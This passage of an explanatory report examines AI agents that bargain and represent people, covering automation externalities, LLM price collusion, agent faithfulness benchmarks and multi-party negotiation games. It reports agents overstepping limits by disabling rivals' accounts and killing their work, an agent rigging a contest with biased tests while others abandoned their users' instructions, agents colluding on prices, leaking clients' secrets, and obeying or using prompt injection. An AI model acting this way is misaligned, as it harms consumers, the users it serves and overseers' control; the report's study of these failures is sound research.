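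Some of the people affected by a bargain cannot instruct an agent, including small children, people with advanced dementia and those not yet born. Someone else has to authorise an agent for them. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a guardian can act for a child only with authority from whoever has the right to govern the child, and that such rights exist only where there is a state. If he was right, free bargaining cannot supply these agents by itself. A legislature can provide representatives, as New Zealand's did in 2017 when it made the Whanganui River a legal person with two human representatives, one nominated by the government and one by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

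A charity and the developer could also each launch an agent for the people who will live downstream in 2100. One agent might argue that those people would want a wetland, and the other that they would prefer a richer city. The future residents could not dismiss either agent for getting it wrong. An agent for future people also has no money to offer, so it can protect them only if the law gives it a power to bargain with, such as a veto over building on flood plains. A legislature willing to grant that veto could simply ban the building, but the veto would be more flexible because the agent could give it up in return for plan C.

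### Firms that would all gain by holding back

*The AI Layoff Trap* describes a harm that, in its model, free negotiation would not fix. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but its former workers then spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

Suppose seven identical firms sell in the same market. A job costs a firm £100 a day if a person does it and £30 if AI does, so automation saves £70. A displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of their lost income from new work or benefits, and so loses £70 a day. Workers spend half their income on what the seven firms sell, so each automated job reduces the firms' combined sales by £35 a day. The loss falls evenly on all seven, so the firm that cut the job bears only £5 of it.

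Firms automate the easiest jobs first. Assume that the cost of fitting AI into one more job starts at zero and rises by £1 a day for every further 1 per cent of jobs automated. A firm acting alone continues until that cost reaches £65, which is the £70 saving minus its own £5 of lost sales, so it automates 65 per cent of its jobs. If the seven firms decided together, they would subtract the full £35 of lost sales from the saving and stop at 35 per cent. In general, if *s* is the saving, *ℓ* the total lost sales across all the firms, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which fitting costs rise, each firm acting alone automates (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs, while the best share for the firms together is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

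The workers lose more income at 65 per cent automation than at 35 per cent, and the owners also do worse. Automation adds an average of £6.13 a day to profits for each original job at 35 per cent, but only £1.63 at 65 per cent. Firms that foresee this still choose 65 per cent, because it is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

Agents for the workers could bargain for severance pay. That would make automation less profitable, and the workers would spend some of the money on the firms' products. But neither a firm nor its own workers have any reason to consider the £30 of sales that the other six firms lose for each automated job. With these figures, severance of about £32 a day would happen to bring automation down to 35 per cent. But workers with a right to keep their jobs would hold out for at least the £70 they lose, which would use up the firm's entire saving. Workers without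 that right might get nothing.

The firms could bargain with one another instead. The next table shows what happens if some of them automate the share that maximises their combined profit while the others keep automating 65 per cent. Profits are in pounds per original job per day, compared with no automation.

| Firms in the agreement | Share of jobs that members automate | Each member's profit | Profit of each firm outside |
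|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1.63 |
| 3 | 55% | 2.13 | 3.13 |
| 6 | 40% | 4.75 | 9.13 |
| 7 | 35% | 6.13 | – |

As with the flood wall, an agreement among all seven firms is best for the group, but a firm that leaves it earns £9.13 instead of £6.13. A second firm then gains by leaving too, and so on until only three members remain.

*The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that the obstacle is incentives rather than transaction costs, which seems slightly too strong. One of its reasons is that firms cannot verify how much of a rival's work AI does, but checking this is itself a transaction cost, which AI auditors might reduce. Even so, perfect enforcement binds only the firms that sign. The firms could write a contract that takes effect only if all seven sign, but a firm that refuses can expect the other six to make a new agreement without it, because they would each get £4.75 instead of £1.63.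 The paper proposes a tax equal to the harm to other firms, here £30 a day for each automated job, which would bring every firm down to 35 per cent without needing anyone's consent.

This result depends heavily on its assumptions. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the effect would reverse and firms would automate too little. If workers spent 5 per cent of their income on the firms' products instead of half, the firms would automate 69.5 per cent of jobs, only slightly more than the 66.5 per cent that would be best for them. The paper's answer is that the rest of the lost spending would hurt other industries. Its basic version also assumes that wages stay fixed and that owners spend none of their profits in the market. Relaxing either assumption narrows the gap, though it usually doesn't close it.

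A more serious objection is that the model adds up money incomes but leaves out the gain from lower prices, as the paper acknowledges when it turns to more productive AI. In the basic version, firms produce just as much after automating, so when spending falls, prices fall too, and people who still have an income get the same goods for less. The argument is therefore stronger as an explanation of why firms would fail to protect themselves than as proof that the public as a whole loses.

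### Prices and rules that nobody authorised

Competitors in that model would do better if they could all agree to hold back. But when the same competitors set prices, their cooperation harms the public, and their agents may cooperate without making an agreement.

Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, uses Hobbes's vocabulary to explain how bargains between represented parties can leave the public out. Hobbes called a representative the "actor" and the person represented the "author", and said the actor's promises bind the author. An AI agent that books a hotel within its instructions fits this description well. But when thousands of agents deal with one another, they also settle on going prices, standard terms and ideas about what counts as a serious offer. Nobody authorised these, but every later agent has to work within them. Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy of this kind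 to emerge by accident unless people design it.

Baronchelli cites his own research, in which language-model agents earned a reward for choosing the same name as their partner. The group could develop a strong preference for one name even when no agent showed that preference individually, so an inspector testing the agents one by one would have missed it. He also cites Laurito and colleagues, who found that AI assistants favoured products and academic papers with AI-written descriptions more than people did. Someone who writes their own job application could lose out because they have no agent.

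Ordinary markets also produce terms that nobody authorised, such as the going rate for a plumber, which most people accept. The lack of authorisation is therefore a weak objection by itself. Baronchelli's better question is whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right. Prices are a hard case because competition law generally treats high prices as illegal collusion only if there was an agreement between firms.

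*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market to show how loyal service to each seller can harm buyers. Four firms make similar products at a cost of 1 each. If every firm chooses its best price for a single round, given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn 0.08 each. A monopolist who owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. Raising the price from 1.33 to 2.05 increases the share of customers who buy nothing from under 2 per cent to nearly a quarter.

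Suppose all four agents already charge 2.05. An agent that cuts its price to 1.50 earns 0.34 for one round, which is 0.14 more than it would have earned by leaving the price alone. If its rivals respond by cutting theirs and every price ends up at 1.33, it earns 0.12 less in every later round. An agent told to maximise long-run profit should therefore leave its price alone, and so should the other three. None of them has lied or disobeyed, and each firm gets what it asked for, but buyers pay 54 per cent more than they would at the competitive price.

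In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that fairly simple programs could learn, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. The programs used Q-learning, a method of finding out by trial and error which actions work best. They also learned to punish a rival's price cut and then gradually return to the higher price. Their training was long and costly, which led some economists to doubt that firms would ever use them.

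Language models can keep prices high without being trained to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. The agents saw each other's past prices but could not otherwise communicate, and their instructions did not mention cooperation. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to a monopolist's when the instructions repeated the importance of long-run profit, while prices rose less when the instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more. When the researchers inserted a note about avoiding price wars into an agent's written plans, it set higher prices, which is good evidence that the prospect of retaliation helped keep prices high.

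In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, so two years of progress had not removed the problem. Even a careful seller might not discover it, because ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion. Customers could therefore overpay even if every seller acted in good faith.

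Later experiments have produced conflicting results on how easily competition returns. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the open model DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. With two sellers, this markup fell to 10 per cent when one agent pursued only immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less access to its rival's past prices.

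Adding sellers protected buyers less well in Lee's market. With four copies of Claude, the firms captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist could make, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT's agents captured none, but only because their prices drifted above a monopolist's. Mixing models from different companies did not reliably help, and the model that pushed prices up tended to earn less than the ones that followed. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for better models. But a regulator should not assume that having four sellers is enough to protect buyers.

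Restricting what agents can see looks more promising. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which the cheapest seller wins every customer, which puts intense pressure on sellers to cut prices. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round still kept prices high. Agents that received summaries of their own profits, and only occasionally updated a range of possible prices, moved towards competitive prices. But buyers also need to see prices to compare them, and a rival's agent can read any price a shop shows its customers.

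Most of this evidence comes from simulations, but some comes from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Giving buyers their own agents would probably help. In most of these experiments a formula stands in for the buyers, and real shopping agents that compared every price would make undercutting more rewarding. But shopping agents can choose only among the prices on offer. *Institutional AI* (2026) also mentions work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit shopping agents' biases, at consumers' expense. Agents on the buying side can harm the public too. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid in auctions. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents often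 bid well below what the item was worth to them. If the seller were a government auctioning radio spectrum, taxpayers would bear the loss.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) found similar behaviour among three to eight Claude agents selling goods with the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

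The same report describes cases where loyal agents leave everybody worse off, including the people they work for. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a computer system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they flooded the system with requests, some of them 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistake. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents with different histories, from different companies, to vary more than this.

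In another test, three copies of a model each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. Each soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose. Some disabled their rivals' accounts or wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. Newer models handled the conflict much better. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended by force or never ended.

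In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents reached a truce by agreeing to hold a contest and keep whichever programming language performed best. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents handed over the program and abandoned their users' instructions, although no user had agreed to a contest.

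## Do agents know and follow what their party wants?

The two agents that lost the Rust contest knew what their users wanted and gave it up anyway. Free bargaining, public hearings and designed rules all depend on agents that represent their parties faithfully. A price for diesel fumes is of little use if the agent has misjudged how much the family minds them. An agent can fail its party because it doesn't know what the party wants, because it knows but acts on something else, or because it also serves the company that supplies it.

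### Five minutes about books

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices (201 people, according to the French technology site Clubic) each brought in a book they wanted to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent for each employee then pitched, haggled and swapped books with the other agents on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to take home a book they would enjoy.

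Participants also ranked 10 books themselves, which let Anthropic check how well the agents had understood them. When comparing two books, the agents chose the same order as their person 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, which seems fair, but the agents still got about four in ten comparisons wrong.

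The agents traded well, and Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A simple calculation shows why better trading would not have helped much. Suppose an agent tries to get whichever of two books it thinks its user prefers, succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and otherwise gets the other book. If it judges 61 per cent of pairs correctly, the user gets the book they prefer about 57 per cent of the time. Perfect trading would raise this only to 61 per cent, while judging 80 per cent of pairs correctly would raise it to 68 per cent with no improvement in trading. An agent can also judge someone's taste well but lack an important fact. In Anthropic's earlier Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned.

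Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, half the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half were told to also try to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often, but the ruthless agents scored only about 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents running on Claude Opus scored 0.12 higher than those running on Claude Haiku, a smaller model.

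The score came from Claude's ranking of the books, so it measures whether an agent got what it believed its person wanted. If that ranking orders 61 per cent of pairs correctly, about 39 of every 100 swaps for a higher-ranked book would disappoint the person. The ranking is probably more reliable for books that are far apart on the list. Even so, the stronger model's advantage in books that people actually enjoyed may well have been smaller than 0.12.

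The instructions had only a small effect, which is discouraging for people who hope to control their agents by wording a prompt carefully. The result is more encouraging for everyone else, because telling agents to be considerate left their users only slightly worse off. However, the participants were colleagues giving away books, and users of considerate agents might lose much more in a dispute over a building site.

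### When a role outweighs the payoffs

An agent can fail to act on its party's values even when they are written out in full. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested this in a four-agent game where no agent could see the others' decisions before choosing. An industrialist chose whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an environmental activist whether to campaign, and a citizen whether to buy cheap or green products.

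The researchers wrote 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, the all-green combination was an equilibrium, meaning no player could gain by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, the equilibrium was pollution, no regulation, no campaign and cheap products. In one of these 12, under a trade embargo on green technology, clean factories could not operate and polluting ones earned seven times their normal profits.

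Some agents received a short description of their role's identity and motives, while others received only the role's name and an instruction to act strategically. The researchers also showed some agents everyone's payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices and let the rest infer them from the story. They ran each version five times on four small open models (two Qwen, one Llama and one Mistral).

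Agents with an identity almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even when they could see the payoffs. With visible payoffs and no identities, the Qwen models reached it 65 to 90 per cent of the time, while Llama and Mistral still did not. A real industrialist would have reason to complain about an agent that avoided this equilibrium, although the neighbours might benefit.

A single agent that ignores its payoffs is enough to prevent the equilibrium, so these figures do not show that every agent did. If each of the four followed its payoffs 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would do so in only 41 per cent of rounds. What a faithful agent should have done is also debatable. If a prompt describes a committed activist but a table shows no net benefit from campaigning, the agent has two conflicting accounts of what its party wants, and a real campaign group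 might prefer it to ignore the table.

Removing the identities did not always make agents better at following payoffs. In the 41 green scenarios, the larger Qwen model reached an equilibrium 96.1 per cent of the time at first, but only 16.6 per cent once the researchers had removed the identities and shown the payoffs. These models are small and now old, but wording also affected GPT-5.2's agents in Hoshino and colleagues' matching markets, so newer models may be sensitive to it too. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that choosing a role description is a governance decision. An official who uses agents to simulate a dispute should at least rerun the simulation with different role descriptions.

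### Secrets, permission and stubborn institutions

Anyone who asks an agent to negotiate a refund gives it private information and some power to make commitments on their behalf. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a test based on five duties that American law expects of human agents. The agent must refuse terms worse than its client's limit, stay within its authority, keep confidences, tell the truth and pursue the available remedies.

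Each simulated client sets two figures. The agent may accept anything at least as good as the first, must ask before accepting anything between the two, and must never accept anything worse than the second. Asking uses one of the agent's ten turns. Many clients also forbid the agent to mention a particular sensitive fact, and 30 per cent tighten their limit partway through. The other side's offers follow fixed rules, so Liu could measure how much a mistake worsens the outcome. If the agent reveals its client's limit, for example, the other side offers exactly that amount and nothing better.

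In one run, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but revealed its client's secret minimum by adding that the client would file a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The provider settled at $145.

Liu tested 17 open models on 1,435 of 1,764 scenarios, which combined 252 situations with seven negotiating tactics. A model succeeded if it reached the right outcome without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. A simple hand-written program scored 92 per cent, though its author knew how the scenarios worked. Across all the models, 48 per cent of agreements involved at least one breach, compared with 18 per cent for the best model.

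Agents were mostly better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. They stated it to the other side in 2 to 80 per cent of runs, depending on the model, but accepted a deal worse than the limit in only 1 to 26 per cent. Revealing the limit in one sentence reduced the hand-written program's share of the available gain from 0.70 to zero. When Liu added such a sentence to two models' messages, their share fell by about 0.3 in comparable deals.

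Some of the institutions falsely told the agent that their offer was final and that it could not appeal. The agents appealed only 56 per cent of the time, although they always could. False deadlines and invented legal limits made almost no difference. The most damaging tactic was *prompt injection*, in which a message contains instructions aimed at the agent, such as a fake compliance check that demands a passport number. The models obeyed such instructions in 5 to 57 per cent of the runs that contained them. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents in a contest at MIT, and Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents also used prompt injection, to extract its opponents' secrets.

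Liu tested no leading commercial model and gave the models little or no time to reason, so the best agents on sale today may do much better. The scripted opponents were also harsher than current language models, which often fail to use a limit they have learned. Still, counting completed deals as evidence that an agent served its client would be unwise, since even the client who got $145 might have been pleased.

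### Agents that also serve someone else

Economists call the person an agent works for the "principal". In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn of "shadow principals", meaning other parties whose aims also shape what the agent does. These could be the company that trained the model, the platform it runs on, or an advertiser.

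Most people will use an agent built by a company, without seeing how it was trained or who selects the information it receives. If the company biases the agent in its own favour, users who believe they alone control it have no reason to look for the bias, so they cannot correct it. Technically skilled users can customise their agents, which leaves everyone else more exposed. People will also trust an agent more the better it has served them, so it can do more harm if it later acts against their interests.

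Advertising could give AI developers a motive to favour sellers over their own users. Advertisers pay for much of the web because people look at it. If agents browse instead, ads lose value, and Stocker and Lehr expect that some of the money could move to AI developers in return for influence over their agents. For example, if an agent finds two equally suitable hotel rooms, one for £100 and one for £106, and the more expensive hotel pays the agent's provider £10, the provider gains by steering its user to that hotel. The user pays £6 more and may never hear of the other room. Baronchelli similarly observes that people with weaker agents could see the deal they got but not the one they might have got.

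Stocker and Lehr make an argument and do not test it experimentally, although search engines and social media are plausible precedents. Competition should restrain providers to some extent, since a company caught taking commissions would lose customers, but this depends on someone detecting the commissions. Auditors could submit the same request many times while changing which hotel pays, provided they know about the payments.

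A provider's influence over agents can also protect the public. For example, a provider that trains agents to refuse to fix prices limits their loyalty to sellers in order to protect customers. This protection would be lost if agents served only their users' interests.

### Mandates, questions and lawyers' duties

In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate. According to NDTV Profit's account of the report, two people familiar with the company's thinking said it wanted to understand how lawyers represent their clients while honouring fair outcomes. It was also considering how often agents should consult their users, and how to judge other AI systems' reliability without becoming increasingly suspicious. Anthropic declined to comment.

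One proposal is a digitally signed document that sets out the user's instructions and the rules the agent must follow. French law has had a similar arrangement between people, the *mandat*, since 1804. It bars a representative from doing anything beyond what the mandate allows. But an AI agent is not a legal person, and Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet".

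With a signed mandate, a landlord's agent could check that a tenant's agent has authority to agree a lease. But if the mandate also stated the highest rent the tenant would pay, showing it would hurt the tenant as much as the disclosures did in Liu's test. The limit therefore has to stay in a part that only the tenant's agent can read. Even then, the mandate would not stop the agent from mentioning the limit in conversation.

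Liu tried several remedies on one Qwen model. A program that blocked unauthorised commitments removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, but the disclosures continued because the program did not read messages. A checklist of duties in the prompt did not significantly change the success rate. Stricter instructions from another benchmark reduced breaches, but they also cut the share of runs that ended in a deal from 59 to 26 per cent, and the success rate fell by 7 points.

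Check-ins address ignorance more directly, since the user can answer the agent's question. In Liu's test, asking a question used only a turn, but real people have other things to do. If an agent handles 40 small matters a week and asks two questions about each, its user has to answer 80 questions and loses much of the time the agent was meant to save. A sensible rule is to ask when the expected cost of a mistake (its chance multiplied by its cost) exceeds the value of the user's time. If the agent has a 39 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, a £20 mistake has an expected cost of £7.80 and is worth a question, but a 50p mistake is not. The rule works only if the agent can roughly estimate its chance of being wrong.

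Outside testers could certify agents before people rely on them. The Collective Intelligence Project proposes to measure how accurately agents represent people, keep looking for gaps, and test whether people can tell an agent's choices from the ones they would have made. Its current work compares models' predictions with survey answers from thousands of people in 70 countries, broken down by demographic group. This is a reasonable start, but a group's average can be a poor guide to the views of one member. If 70 per cent of a group supports banning petrol cars, an agent that always supports the ban misrepresents the other 30 per cent. Certifiers would have to test personal agents on individuals, as Project Swap did.

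Duties modelled on those of lawyers would deal best with shadow principals. A lawyer generally cannot take secret payments from the other side, and an equivalent rule would forbid the hotel commission unless the user knew of it and agreed. Lawyers also may not lie to a court or help a client commit fraud, but these limits do less to protect outsiders. A developer's lawyer who has said nothing false usually has no duty to speak up for people downstream.

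### Whether perfect loyalty would help the public

If the remedies worked and every agent did what its party wanted, the public would gain where the main problem is that officials or markets lack information about people. But pricing agents would still keep prices high, and the firms in *The AI Layoff Trap* would still automate more than is good for them.

Separate agents can serve a group badly even when its members' interests mostly coincide. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulations of everyday shared tasks, such as managing a joint budget or placing a group food order. In all four, groups did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents stalled as the teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.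 A designated leader and clear priorities helped with the shared budget, and blocking orders until agents had read their messages helped with the food orders.

Much of this comes from poor coordination rather than loyalty, and a group planning lunch could realistically use one agent for everyone. A shared agent is much less attractive for a developer and residents who oppose the developer, because whoever controls the agent would control the dispute.

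What a perfectly loyal agent does also depends on what its party wants, and many people want more than their own gain. In the river example, the three represented parties preferred plan B to plan C because the figures did not include any concern they had for the people downstream. If each party cared about a gain or loss downstream a quarter as much as its own, plan A would be worth 2.25 less to each of them, because it takes 9 from the residents downstream. Plan B would be worth 0.75 less, and plan C would be worth 0.5 more.

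| | Developer | Neighbours | City | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 6.75 | −0.25 | 1.75 | 8.25 | (neighbours refuse) |
| Plan B | 4.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 10.75 | 44.9 |
| Plan C | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 11.5 | 55.1 |

Plan C now has the highest total and the highest product, so loyal agents should choose it whether or not the parties can pay one another, even though the people downstream still have no agent. Agents that knew only about money and floor space would have chosen plan A or plan B and failed their own clients as well as the public.

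A weight of a quarter may be optimistic, particularly for the developer. A company's agent will normally have instructions to pursue profit, even if the company's employees care about floods. If the developer puts no weight on the people downstream, plan C wins on both measures only if the neighbours and the city care about those people a little over 0.3 times as much as they care about themselves. Their agents would also have to learn that they care this much, and a five-minute chat about noise and parking probably would not reveal it.

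## Do agents find agreements that are good for all parties present?

In the river example, anyone could read every party's gains from a table, and there were only three plans to compare. Real negotiators know only their own gains, and a project with a few open questions can have hundreds of possible plans. So even agents that know exactly what their parties want may settle on one plan when another would have been better for every party. Researchers study this with invented disputes, where they set every party's values and can work out which deals the agents missed.

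### Six parties and 720 deals

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise for teaching negotiation. A company wants to build something like an airport, and a second party, which would provide the budget, can veto the project. The other four parties include an environmental league and a local labour union. The six parties negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

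Each party has a secret score for every option, and a deal's value to that party is the sum of its scores for the five options chosen, up to 100. A union might give 40 points to a rule that reserves jobs for local workers and none to any choice of site. Each party also has a secret minimum, below which it would prefer no deal. The talks last 24 turns, four for each agent. On its turn, an agent reads the last six messages, reasons in private notes, and then publicly supports an earlier deal or proposes another. The company then makes a final proposal, which passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the company and the funder. Only 55 of the 720 possible deals would pass, and 12 of those would meet all six parties' minimums.

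With the best instructions the researchers found, GPT-4 ended 81 per cent of games with a deal that passed, and 33 per cent with one that satisfied everybody. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 20 and 8 per cent. A deal chosen at random would pass about 8 per cent of the time, so GPT-4 was clearly finding common ground. But in 48 per cent of its games, the deal that passed left one party worse off than no deal would have. That party was never the company or the funder, because the rules protected them.

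Abdelnabi and colleagues measured success by the share of deals that passed, and also tracked the six parties' average score. They did not measure how deals affected anyone outside the negotiation, although the six parties were an unusually broad group that included an environmental league, which many real negotiations would leave out.

The researchers then told some agents to be greedy or hostile. GPT-4's success rate fell from 81 to 57 per cent when one of the parties seeking limits on the project put its own score first, and to 27 per cent when the company did. A saboteur that secretly wanted no deal reduced the rate to 63 per cent, or to 58 per cent if the researchers also told it which party to isolate. That party scored lower in the final deal, and the attack worked best when the saboteur shared the preferences of the company and the funder.

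### What newer models achieve

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the game with more models. Two small models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did best. They reached a passing deal in 90 and 95 per cent of games, and one that satisfied all six parties in 65 and 55 per cent. GPT-4o reached a passing deal in 75 per cent of games and satisfied all six parties in 10 per cent.

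A very simple program also did well, satisfying all six parties 47 per cent of the time, far more often than GPT-4o. Each party in turn takes the current deal and changes one issue at a time in its own favour, in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum. The models' poor results in this game therefore seem to be due more to how they negotiated than to a shortage of good deals. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also checked the sum of the parties' scores, their product and the lowest score. These three measures mostly rose and fell together, so the better models were not raising the total by sacrificing one party.

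The findings about bad behaviour held up less well. A greedy environmental league *raised* GPT-4o mini's success rate from 55 to 80 per cent, and a saboteur raised it to 90 per cent. There were only 20 games of each kind, so the rise from 55 to 80 per cent amounts to five games. A greedy company did lower success for all three models that the two groups tested, though only by two games for GPT-4o mini. This is also the most plausible effect, since the company has a veto and makes the final proposal.

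*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder version of the game. Five parties negotiate 20 times in a row, a deal passes only if four of them vote for it, and one party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. In every game, at least one possible deal meets the minimums of all four honest parties, who have enough votes to pass it. In the main version, two of those four are hard bargainers.

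| Model | Games ending in a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning switched off | 99.5% | 67.8% |

The model that agreed most often was also the worst at protecting the parties it represented. By contrast, Grok's hard bargainers voted against 81 per cent of the proposals that met their own minimums, and Gemini's voted against 72 per cent, usually to hold out for something better. One agent turned down a deal worth 77 points to hold out for 92.

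Most agents soon worked out who the saboteur was. When Sarker and colleagues had them rate one another after each game, they trusted the saboteur least in 82 per cent or more of ratings by the fifth game. The ratings alone did not significantly increase agreement. Some honest agents rejected a good deal because they expected the saboteur to reject it and thought this would make it fail, although four votes were enough to pass it. Explicit advice on how to use the ratings raised Grok's agreement rate from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent in a version with only one hard bargainer. The advice also raised welfare, measured by how far the honest parties ended up above their minimums, by about 45 per cent, but this measure again covered only parties at the table.

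*From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that agents acting as buyers and sellers also reached agreements more reliably than they reached good ones. They ran out of time in at most 8.2 per cent of negotiations, but often missed chances to trade one term of a contract against another. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 42.3 overall, far below the theoretical maximum.

### Losses that have nothing to do with rivalry

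Conflicting interests may not explain all of these missed gains. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that shared a single reward and so had no conflict. The agents had to plan a menu or divide up tasks, but each knew only some of the relevant facts. The researchers compared them with one agent that knew all the facts.

When the facts were numbers, two copies of GPT-5.1 planned menus worth 96 per cent of the best possible reward, close to the single agent's 97. When some of the facts were incomplete descriptions of what guests liked, the pair got only 56 per cent, while the single agent got 91. When dividing up tasks, agents working together got 80 per cent and the single agent got 92. On the numerical menus, GPT-4.1 mini got 95 per cent alone but only 12 per cent as a pair. The models had their built-in reasoning switched off, so current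 agents may do much better. Discussion occasionally helped, because one agent caught another's mistakes.

Advocate agents face this difficulty on top of their conflicting interests. A site plan depends on many facts that are easier to describe than to count, such as which trees the neighbours care about. Even three agents with the same goal could lose some of those facts before reaching a decision.

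### Value created, transferred and destroyed

With only two parties, researchers can compare agents with what game theory predicts for perfectly rational bargainers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) does this for 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a shop. Each unit costs the seller $30 to make and sells for $60 in the shop. The shop's agent knows whether demand will be about 80 units or about 40, while the seller's agent considers the two equally likely. The two agents take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

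An unsold unit and a missed sale each cost the two firms a combined $30, so their expected joint profit is highest when the order equals average demand. That profit is about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low, and the payment only determines how the firms divide it.

The shop's private knowledge of demand can still reduce joint profit. Suppose the seller can keep 90 per cent of the joint profit it thinks is available. A shop that admits demand is high orders 80 units and keeps $216. If it pretends demand is low, it gets 40 units on the terms meant for a low-demand shop, sells them all and keeps about $335. The shop gains about $119 by pretending, but joint profit falls from $2,160 to $1,200.

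Liang and Xu compared the agents with the game's equilibrium, in which each side learns what it can from the other's offers. The results below come from 2,160 negotiations in which each model played both sides.

| | Share of maximum joint profit | Rounds | Share left after the cost of delay | Deals that lose one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | – |
| Flagship models | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
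| Mid-tier models | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Older basic models | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

On average, the agents created 95.4 per cent of the available value. Poor contract terms accounted for 2.9 of the missing 4.6 points, failed talks for 1.1, and deals that lost one side money for 0.6. Shops with high demand ordered 7.1 per cent less than the ideal quantity. Some may have been hiding their demand, since their private reasoning sometimes included plans to do so.

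The losses from delay look far larger, but they depend on a rate that Liang and Xu chose. They told the agents that each extra round would shrink a party's gains by between 10 and 60 per cent, whereas a real round between AI agents takes seconds. They call this column a stress test. Delay would matter more if a manager had to approve every offer.

Value *transferred* depended mostly on which side lost less by waiting. That side got more of the profit, though the agents split it more evenly than theory predicts. Where a rational shop would get about 13 per cent of the profit, the AI shops got 40 per cent, and where it would get 91 per cent, they got 71 per cent. A loss-making contract is also largely a transfer, because when a shop overpays by $100, the seller gains $100. Joint profit does not show these transfers, so anyone who uses such agents should also check each side's result.

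The welfare measure here is the joint profit of two firms. It leaves out the shop's customers, who may want 80 units and find only 40 on the shelves. In this market, though, larger orders benefit both the firms and their customers.

### When knowing more spoils the deal

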